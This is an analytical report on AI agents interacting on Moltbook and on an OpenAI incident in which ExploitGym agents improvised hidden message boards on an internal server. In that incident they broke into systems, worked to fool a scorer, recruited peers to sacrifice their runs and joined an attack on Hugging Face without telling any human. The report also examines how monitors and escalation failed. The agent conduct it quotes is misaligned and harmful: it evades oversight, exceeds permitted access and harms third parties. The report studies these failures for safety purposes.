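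The files also influenced where agents posted and whom they answered. Every posting example in the 41 archived copies that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected used m/general, and 63.4% of all posts went there. The routine checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts, which helps explain why agents rarely returned to threads they had started. Under the rules, agents were to follow others only rarely. Some of the agents' apparent indifference to one another therefore came from their instructions.

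Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to put replies to an agent's own posts first, ask agents to upvote what they enjoyed and tell them not to post just because time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and agents took part in their own threads about as rarely as before. The data cover only four days after the change and have no comparison group, but they suggest that an explicit instruction does not always change behaviour quickly.

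Zerhoudi and colleagues separate behaviour that changed with the files, such as the volume of posts, from behaviour that stayed the same through every change. They attribute the unchanged behaviour to the underlying models. It includes an agreeable tone and similar profiles (62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology). A post can thus have at least three sources besides anything the agents worked out among themselves: the owner's prompt, the platform's instructions and the model's training.

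This weakens the claim by Zhang and colleagues that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and religion within days. Their evidence is mostly keyword counts, and they leave open whether agents shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data. But Li found that only 2.46% of posts matched the wording of the topics suggested in the instruction files. Although that search would miss paraphrases, the result suggests that the files influenced when and where agents posted more than what they wrote.

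### Risky posts and how other agents responded

Two studies rated content on the same five-level scale, with very different results.

| Rating | Jiang and colleagues: 44,376 posts up to 31 January | Zerhoudi and colleagues: about 2.5 million posts and comments up to 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73.0% | 39.2% |
| Edgy (irony or mild provocation) | 8.4% | 33.3% |
| Toxic (insults or hate) | 10.4% | 3.1% |
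| Manipulative | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Malicious (such as scams or instructions for abuse) | 1.4% | 7.2% |

The last three levels together make up 18.6% of the first collection and 27.6% of the second. Moltbook may have become worse, but the rating method also changed. Jiang and colleagues had a language model read each post. Zerhoudi and colleagues used those ratings as examples and gave each new item the rating of the examples closest to it in meaning. The first method rated 39.7% of political posts safe, while the second rated only 0.2% of political content safe. Much of that difference probably comes from the change in method, since a warning about a scam can be close enough in meaning to the scam itself to get the same rating.

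A few accounts also had a large effect. In the worst hour that Jiang and colleagues recorded, on 31 January, 66.7% of posts were harmful. In the larger collection, ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious items. Those ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so voting did not restrain them. But Moltbook could have removed about a fifth of these items by suspending the ten accounts.

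Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied instructions that agents gave one another and found "action-inducing" language in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. A post qualified if it contained a word such as "use", "run" or "should", so the figure is not the share of dangerous instructions. These posts drew more warnings and slightly fewer endorsements than other posts, and Manik and Wang see the extra warnings as an early form of social regulation. But their program also identified warnings by keywords, such as "unsafe" and "risky", which agents would naturally use when discussing security.

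Zhang and colleagues looked at posts that seemed designed to manipulate or attack other agents. Of the responses, 7.5% were defensive, 4.9% were compliant and 17.0% treated the post as an interesting philosophical question. Most of the rest were neutral. The four posts with the highest scores all used the language of awakening or liberation to urge agents to throw off limits that people had set. Three came from accounts in Li's group of four. Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones on average, but these four received more than half of the attack posts' total points. Earlier evidence also suggests that scripts cast many of Moltbook's votes.

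The replies to a post do not show whether agents that agreed to an instruction carried it out, or whether warnings from other agents prevented anything. Manik and Wang had no information on what agents did after reading a post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts with attack commands and designs for teams of attacking agents, but also at least fifteen posts in which the same command failed with the same error. The danger depends largely on what the agents reading these posts could do on their owners' machines, which none of these studies observed. Limiting an agent's access protects its owner much better than warnings from other agents do.

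### Who could see and stop what

Four parties could have overseen the agents on Moltbook, and each had a different part of the record.

| Party | Could see | Could not see | Could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The agent's instructions and, if the software kept it, its transcript | Who was behind the other accounts | Their own agent, or its access to the site and to tools |
| Platform | Posts, private messages, votes and account records | What prompted a post, or what readers' agents did next | Any account or post; it could also change every agent's checklist |
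| Outside researcher | Public posts, most comments and vote totals | Private messages, voters and transcripts | Nothing directly |
| Model developer | Text passing through its own service | Agents running on other companies' models or on a local one | Its model's answers, or a customer's access |

Only records on the owner's side could show whether a post followed a scheduled check or an instruction the owner had just typed. Li tried to infer this from timing, and a transcript would often have settled it. But owners had no duty to publish transcripts, and an owner who wanted to pass as an autonomous agent had good reason not to.

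Price and colleagues had to work with an incomplete copy of Moltbook because the public interface gave them at most 100 comments per post and left out voters' names and replies to comments. They decided not to make any claims about who or what had written the posts, which was the safer choice but left authorship unresolved.

A developer could see a suspicious request and refuse it, but might not know that hundreds of other agents had received the same text. Researchers would also have had trouble knowing which developer to warn, because only 1.5% of agents named their model in their profile. Of those, 89% named Anthropic's Claude. None of these studies describes a developer intervening.

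The platform had the most power, but in its first days it did not control its own records. On 31 January, Wiz found that a missing access rule let anyone on the internet read and change Moltbook's database. The exposed data included the keys of all registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services. An outsider with an agent's key could post as that agent. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code. Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

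Wiz confirmed that it could edit existing posts by changing one. It does not report that anyone else did so maliciously, but it says the flaw calls into question the integrity of all content from that period. Every study that covers January therefore relies on posts that someone other than the account holder could have written or altered. The risk to owners was greater, because anyone who could edit a popular post could put instructions in front of thousands of agents at once.

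Moltbook later tried to check that its authors were AI. From 25 February, an agent had to solve a maths puzzle before its post became publicly visible. The share of posts waiting for verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%, but the share flagged as spam also rose, from 8.3% to 15.6%. The site relaxed its rules on following at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the rise in spam. The puzzle could not have proved that an AI wrote a post, since a person can ask a model for the answer. Proving which agent or owner is behind a message requires a different kind of scheme.

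Meta said on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, as Republic World's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026) reported. The founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join its AI research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta did not disclose the price and praised the founders' approach of connecting agents through an "always-on directory". Such a directory is much less useful if nobody can verify its entries. The purchase also gave control of the platform to a model developer, which could in principle compare Moltbook's records with those of any agents running on Meta's own service.

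The site was still busy in the autumn. De Marzo and colleagues had counted more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by early October, and on 6 November Atlantico's *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous* (2026) described thousands of agents posting and debating there. By 5 March, five days before Meta's announcement, Moltbook had limits for new agents, a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general and the verification puzzle. The archived instruction files that Zerhoudi and colleagues compared end on that date, and none of the studies establishes which of these measures Meta kept.

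## OpenAI's package server: how isolated agents came to work together

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other on one of its internal servers and began to cooperate. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, they had hard tasks to finish, and nobody had given them a place to talk. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They also exploited flaws in several shared systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this activity as the most severe of its kind that the company has found from its models.

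### From one note to a message board

The server supplied the agents with software packages and ran a program called Artifactory. Many of the agents had no internet access, but they all used the same login details for the server, so they could create the first message board without breaking in, by leaving files there that other agents could see.

The cooperation began by accident on 8 May, when an agent in training wrote a file to the server while looking for a way to reach online documents that it needed to fill in a spreadsheet but could not open. Four days later, a different agent lacked a protein database file, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note asking others to "upload if found!" The agent doubted this would work, writing "but likely no" in its chain of thought. By 13 May, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own.

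These dates come from OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, which covers an earlier conference talk, reports that the first note to other agents appeared within a day of the start of testing on 7 May. The article probably treats the accidental file and the later request as one event.

By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly thanks to information on the board. A month later they gained administrator access to the server and shared what they learned from it. On 4 July their traffic brought the server down. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and switched to a fresh installation on 6 July, which erased every message. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following night the agents had two new boards.

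### The second start

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some with budgets large enough to run for days. At about 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some of the agents started exchanging messages in one part of the server. About five hours later, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 opened a message board in another part, unaware of the earlier messages.

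PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents. Its first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The letters "zz" put the message at the top of the list that other agents would see. In the rest, the agent named the task, stated the obstacle and asked for ideas. METR found that other agents often understood such terse messages at once, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

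Three hours after that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. When one of them found the board, it reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 had started the board but did not realise this, and it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

Within four hours the agents had also worked out how the test generates its flags, so each could produce the right answer without doing the task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. One post warned, "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". The published test includes this check, but OpenAI's version did not.

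Most of the group's work over the next four days went into fooling a check that did not exist. A lone agent that read the paper could also have assumed that OpenAI scored the test in the published way, but newcomers to the board picked up this assumption from the posts there. Agents called any agent that had already seen its own flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it.

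### How the agents divided the work

METR sorted the posts from 7 to 13 July by type, mostly from their opening words. The shares are calculated from its counts.

| Type of post | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
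| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The coordination figure is probably too low, because a reply that contained an order counts as information rather than coordination. The agents certainly answered one another, since by a strict count 24,778 messages were replies that named their sender or recipient.

Requests for help were especially common on the first evening. Some of the agents that answered were working on the same task, and these "exact duplicates" formed teams. On the morning of 9 July, a new agent announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes so that the new agent could take over the research.

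The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", it reasoned, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were busy with the attack. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Nine of 30 agents METR picked at random had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

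Nobody had appointed the coordinator, and it could not make other agents obey. Its influence came largely from a long budget, inherited notes and a willingness to hand out jobs. It also steered the group towards its own problem. The coordinator was "poisoned", and more than 15% of the jobs it assigned concerned ways to manipulate transcripts, a larger share than the topic had on the board as a whole.

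### Conventions, and what happened when they failed

Agents developed rules as they ran into trouble. Any agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to object to a plan, or GO to approve one, and some shared files had an "owner", the only agent supposed to change them. In one case, an owner went silent and its file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the one-writer rule. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, waited for vetoes, and restored the file when none came. When the owner returned, it posted "thanks_D_takeover".

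Other agents followed the rules in form only. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed a file despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. During the attack, one group complained about another's traffic on machines both were using and said that they had "ignored our pause requests."

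Mailboxes became a convention because agents copied each other. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a place for messages addressed to itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created its own, apparently independently, because the main list had grown too long to read comfortably. Nobody wrote to that mailbox for another five hours. A third appeared later that day, and within seven minutes another agent had looked at it and copied the pattern. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July. On Moltbook, a change this widespread often came from a new instruction file instead.

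Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action by mistake. Agents then began to use digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. However, nothing tied a key to a particular run or model, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

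### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments needed volunteers, because the agent that ran one would probably fail its own task while the agents still running benefited. An experiment might crash the program the agent needed for its task, or require the agent to end its run early so that others could learn how the scorer behaved.

On 9 July an agent reported that its sandbox had crashed and then come back. Others wanted to know whether they could cause this deliberately, and one urged a peer with little budget left to try. The peer announced its test and never reported back, and METR found that its transcript ends there. Within ten minutes of the announcement, another agent had posted "LIKELY_PERMANENT_DO_NOT_TEST_SAME".

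The coordinator later assigned long-running agents to find others that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to take part in experiments. One volunteer received approval on the condition "if_you_accept_permadeath". When a second tried to delay, a recruiter reminded it that the result could save "hundreds" and asked it to "please honor commit". The volunteer weighed its reluctance against the value to the others and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". METR could not confirm that it went through with the test.

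The volunteers were often less selfless than they seem, because many were already "poisoned" and expected to fail whatever they did. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero". The agent that invented one kind of experiment on the scorer set it up in its own sandbox, then removed it minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high. Even so, METR found many agents helping others with no visible benefit to themselves, and noticed none that tried to use the others' work without contributing.

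Some of the experiments worked. On 11 July a volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen agents, sent back the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. The scorer runs only after an agent has submitted, so no agent could have used this information about its own run. It was useful only because other agents could still read the board after the volunteer's run had ended.

The larger project still failed. By 13 July the agents had found no general way past the scorer they imagined, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them. The agents also made confident but wrong forecasts of when sandboxes would reset, and one of these led others to rush their experiments. METR warns that the AI agents that read most of the transcripts for it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have made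 the cooperation look more impressive than it was.

### Joining the attack, and refusing

No single agent planned the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there that might contain useful records, and asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials. The next day an agent called 38148c found some that users had exposed online, and posted them. Early on 11 July 38148c found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent repeated this and shared the result, hundreds of agents stopped their current work and turned to Hugging Face. Agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories.

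METR's participation figures refer to different groups. About 1,200 agents used the board at some point between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's best-known figure covers the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined, although some may have joined only briefly. About 20% of agents were taking part until the first agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files.

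By the afternoon of 11 July several new coordinators were assigning agents to "lanes" of the attack. One of them, JAN183411, asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared the next step, and at least one other agent reasoned that it should wait for permission. Around 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped at the same time, and METR could not establish why. The eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by then or soon afterwards. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

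Many agents recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. A few declined to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as reasoning, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't" (RCE means running one's own commands on someone else's computer). Some went further and took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A more typical response was, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

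Agents sometimes ruled out particular actions even as the intrusion continued. One considered sending a polite email to the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. It attributed the objection to 38148C, apparently the agent that had found and shared the stolen credentials.

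In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack, and none that tried. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user". Some took their concerns to the message board instead.

Agents could use the board even if they had never communicated with the agents that wrote on it. After 13 July, the activity moved to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas on the server that agents had used for messages.

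### Which causes are established

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from each other. It gives much better evidence for some of these than for others.

The link to impossible tasks is the firmest. Before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

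$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$

A gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. The obvious reason for it is that an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps looking for help if it can't.

However, the tasks that OpenAI's models never solved are not necessarily the same as the impossible ones. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that the models never solved. OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so the models may have passed some impossible tasks by other routes. Hard tasks also cannot fully explain why agents ended up on the board. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the tasks, several thousand had a task that was never solved, but only about 1,200 agents ended up there.

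The evidence partly supports persistence as a reason the agents came to work together. OpenAI varied how much reasoning agents could do, and those allowed more were more likely to use the message board. Since OpenAI chose the amounts, this is closer to an experiment than most of the evidence. But any agent that runs longer has more time to find the board, even if its model has not learned to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence, and METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to that model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither account includes the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model, so these shares do not show that the persistent model was more likely to join.

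OpenAI's most speculative claim is that training with an official collaboration tool led the models to improvise channels of their own, and it hedges this with "believes" and "likely". The company reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. This is good evidence that the behaviour worsened during training, but it doesn't show that the official tool caused it.

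Another possibility is that the model learned from the boards themselves. OpenAI says it trained the agents behind the July board while the earlier board and the unintended internet access were available. Agents that found help there may have scored better, and training would then have reinforced the search for such channels. Both explanations could be true. Training one copy of the model without the collaboration tool and another without any shared server could separate them, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. If the model learned even partly from the boards, wiping the server in July could not have been enough, because the model would still tend to look for such channels after the messages were gone.

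In individual cases, agents clearly adopted goals from their peers. One had paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" It is much less clear how often this kind of influence determined what an agent did. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most recruits, allowing several motives for each. The labelling agents found an interest in the scorer in 97, a search for solutions or other agents' records in 89, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

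By those numbers, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with their own task, and relatively few because someone told them to. But their belief that they needed to understand the scorer had come largely from the board. Peers can change what an agent does by changing what it believes, and a monitor that looks only for orders would miss this.

OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products, and the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The agents' behavior therefore depended heavily on their immediate setup, not just on their training. But the experiment measured break-ins, so it doesn't show whether the agents would also have stopped writing to each other.

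The communication between agents arose in May and then twice on one day in July, so it does not fit OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", though that description may be fair for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been improvising message boards of several kinds since May, and a separate group of agents left messages on public websites.

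### Five agents in a shared folder

In September 2026, the blogger snats tried to reproduce the behaviour on a small scale, as described in *The agents, they just want to talk*. Five GPT-5.6 agents shared a folder and had tools to list, read and write files in it. Each agent had a limited supply of tokens, the small units of text a model produces, and could draw more from a common pool. The agents' instructions were to "live as long as possible" and to watch the folder for tasks, but no task arrived.

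In the first run each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool with 2,000, topped up every few minutes. The agents soon realised that they were sharing the space. At first they raced for the pool, then they began leaving each other notes about cooperating. In the second run each agent started with only 2,000 tokens, and all of them had to write in a single file and sign their names. This time the agents discovered that a design mistake in the software let them take tokens from one another. They promised cooperation in public while planning to drain particular agents' tokens, and one took 1,750 tokens from another.

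The experiment shows that current agents easily notice one another in a shared folder. It is weak evidence about why OpenAI's agents started to communicate, because the instructions told the agents in the experiment to leave "observations, questions, or useful updates" in the folder. snats left out a task, believing that OpenAI's agents had never had one, but their tasks were the main reason they looked for help. The experiment also had no comparison group, and the post presents only a few runs. The second run changed the file, the names and the budgets at once, so the theft cannot be attributed to any one of them. GPT-5.6 is also one of the two models from the incident, so the result cannot show whether the behavior comes from OpenAI's training or would appear in any capable model.

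Still, the thefts suggest one reason why OpenAI's agents got along as well as they did. OpenAI's agents mostly shared information, which an agent can share without losing, while snats' agents competed for tokens, each of which only one agent could spend. OpenAI's agents also quarrelled when they needed the same machines or files at the same time.

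## OpenAI's monitoring: what it missed and what was changed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. Its staff saw the message board in late May, identified it again in late June, and in early July rebuilt the server that hosted it, but each time the tests continued or soon resumed. Many of the reforms produce more alerts, but most of the failures happened after someone had already noticed a problem.

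### Four warnings in eight weeks

The first warning came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI describes no response to this in its technical report.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was scanning it for open connections. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the staff on call then advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and two days later they were running their own code on it.

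The server failed late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, including an unauthorised account. They rebuilt the server, kept the old storage and told the software's maker about the flaw. This was a reasonable way to handle a software flaw, but the leaders in charge did not recognise the message board or its importance, and testing resumed on 7 July.

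OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual account activity around the package server. The activity came from agents that were breaking into OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week after the attack ended, largely because other agents were breaking into its systems.

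### Where the warnings stopped

Recording the agents' activity was the smallest problem. Months later, OpenAI could still tell that an agent had written a file to the server on 20 April, and METR could follow conversations among hundreds of agents.

A bigger gap was that no monitor read the agents' text while they worked on ExploitGym. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from cybersecurity tools, and the one on 5 July followed a server failure. Cybersecurity tools can detect an agent that scans a network, but they are unlikely to notice one that asks another agent for help. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do. Such an estimate is a poor basis for deciding what to monitor, since the purpose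 of ExploitGym was to find out what the model could do.

Staff also misjudged what they did read. The responders on 27 June understood how the agents were using the server but didn't recognize what this could lead to. Their advice looks worse now than it must have at the time, when the alert was about a network scan and no outside company had reported an attack.

The most damaging failure was probably in escalation, or getting warnings to people who could act on them. Staff had identified the board ten days before testing resumed on 7 July, yet the leaders who handled the server failure did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. A monitor would have given OpenAI more warnings, but an accurate warning on 27 June had not stopped the test.

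### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

A chain-of-thought monitor is a separate language model that receives an agent's transcript, including its reasoning, and a description of what to look for. It rates how serious or likely any misbehaviour is and sends an alert if the rating passes a threshold. A person or a more thorough program then investigates. OpenAI's monitors look for problems including deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security.

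The reasoning is useful because actions alone are often ambiguous. An agent that saves a small file on a package server may just be doing its job. If it has written in its reasoning that another agent might see the file and reply, the monitor can tell what the file is for. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper, found that monitors did better in practical settings when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The paper recommended investing in monitoring reasoning alongside other methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

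By March 2026 OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, and some that they had not. This is limited evidence of how much the monitor could catch, because the problems users notice are likely to be the easy ones. But the results show that OpenAI had a working monitor two months before agents started the first message board.

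OpenAI monitored the coding agents, whose work employees usually checked anyway, but not the tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents it had told to break into software. An automated scorer evaluated the ExploitGym agents' work, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards in these tests to measure the models' full capabilities.

Another case from July shows that OpenAI could respond to problems when it was monitoring a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group inside the company had been using. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed. The company published the post on 20 July, the same day it learned of its own role in the Hugging Face attack.

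*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators check several claims about a developer's monitors separately. The first three are that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a serious case, and that the developer can trust them. In July OpenAI's monitors did not cover every internal use, so it hardly mattered how good they were.

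### What it takes to read the record

METR's investigation gives an idea of the time and money a careful reading of transcripts takes. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between late July and mid-August. They used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the credits also paid for reading the board and for experiments.

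Besides money, the investigators depended on OpenAI for access to its models and for transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe repeatedly asking for a higher usage limit, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. OpenAI chose which transcripts to hand over. After METR pointed out gaps in the first sets, the company supplied a broader one for the last visit. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

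Even with all this computing power, the investigators misunderstood some of what they read. "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, usually that of the board's main coordinator, but until their third visit they thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also relied on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable", and agents had altered parts of some transcripts.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym alone, and reading 30,000 transcripts at $300 each would cost $9 million. A routine monitor has to be much cheaper, so it can only screen for signs of trouble.

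Hall and Thompson tested how well current models detect reward hacking and sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) in human-labelled transcripts of AI models working on benchmark tasks. When they set the threshold so that 5% of harmless transcripts caused a false alarm, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task.

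Even a small false-alarm rate is a problem when misbehaviour is rare. If a share $r$ of runs contains misbehaviour, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alerts that are real is

$P = \frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$

Suppose one run in a thousand is bad, and the monitor performs as it did in the sandbagging test, catching 80% of bad runs and wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. Then $P$ is about 0.016, or roughly 62 false alarms for every bad run it catches. Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are good for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not when catching almost every case is very important.

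If 1,200 of the 30,000 agents were using the message board after several days in July, about 40% of this monitor's alerts would have been real. The best time to intervene was the first evening, when only a few dozen agents had found the board, but real alerts would have been much rarer then. Grouping the alerts could have helped by showing that dozens of supposedly unrelated runs had all begun to mention the same board. Checking each transcript separately would not reveal that pattern.

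### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began by blocking ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had overlooked because that version was getting little use.

The company announced further measures on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Constantin, monitoring became mandatory for all reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already covered all tool use by Astra, OpenAI's next major model, since 7 August. The new monitoring includes classifiers that check a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at every token. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for about two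 weeks on models meant for release and put its largest training run on hold. The attack was one reason. Another was that the company had found that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. This rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

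However, the responders confirmed that the alert of 27 June was real and still let the test continue. The new rule would have forced a pause only if OpenAI had ranked the alert among the most severe. OpenAI is developing a severity ranking that covers unauthorised coordination between agents, and it plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can order a pause. These changes address the failure of late June more directly than the new monitors do, although they have attracted less attention.

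In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI admits that a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, is still an aspiration.

### Would the new system have worked?

OpenAI estimates that the monitor it had by late August would have caught the first relevant activity in July and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The new message board opened about 60 hours before that breach, so the warning would probably have come 24 to 60 hours ahead, leaving enough time to stop the test if someone had decided to.

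The estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote very openly about what they were doing, but it is weak evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI expanded and revised its monitoring after the incident, knowing what these agents had done and how they had described it, and a monitor revised with that knowledge will tend to do well on the same incident. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitor had sent hundreds of other alerts that week, staff might have overlooked the important one. METR did not check the estimate, because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the scope of its investigation.

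A fairer test would fix the monitor in advance, try it on incidents its designers had not seen, include plenty of ordinary work, and count both misses and false alarms. Some of the checks described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) come closer to this. Besides replaying recorded incidents, the company simulates attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitors.

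A live case from September is better evidence than the replay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that on 20 September an agent in training sent a question to a chatbot outside OpenAI. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. If this was one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI exceeded its own limit by about two hours. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added further barriers.

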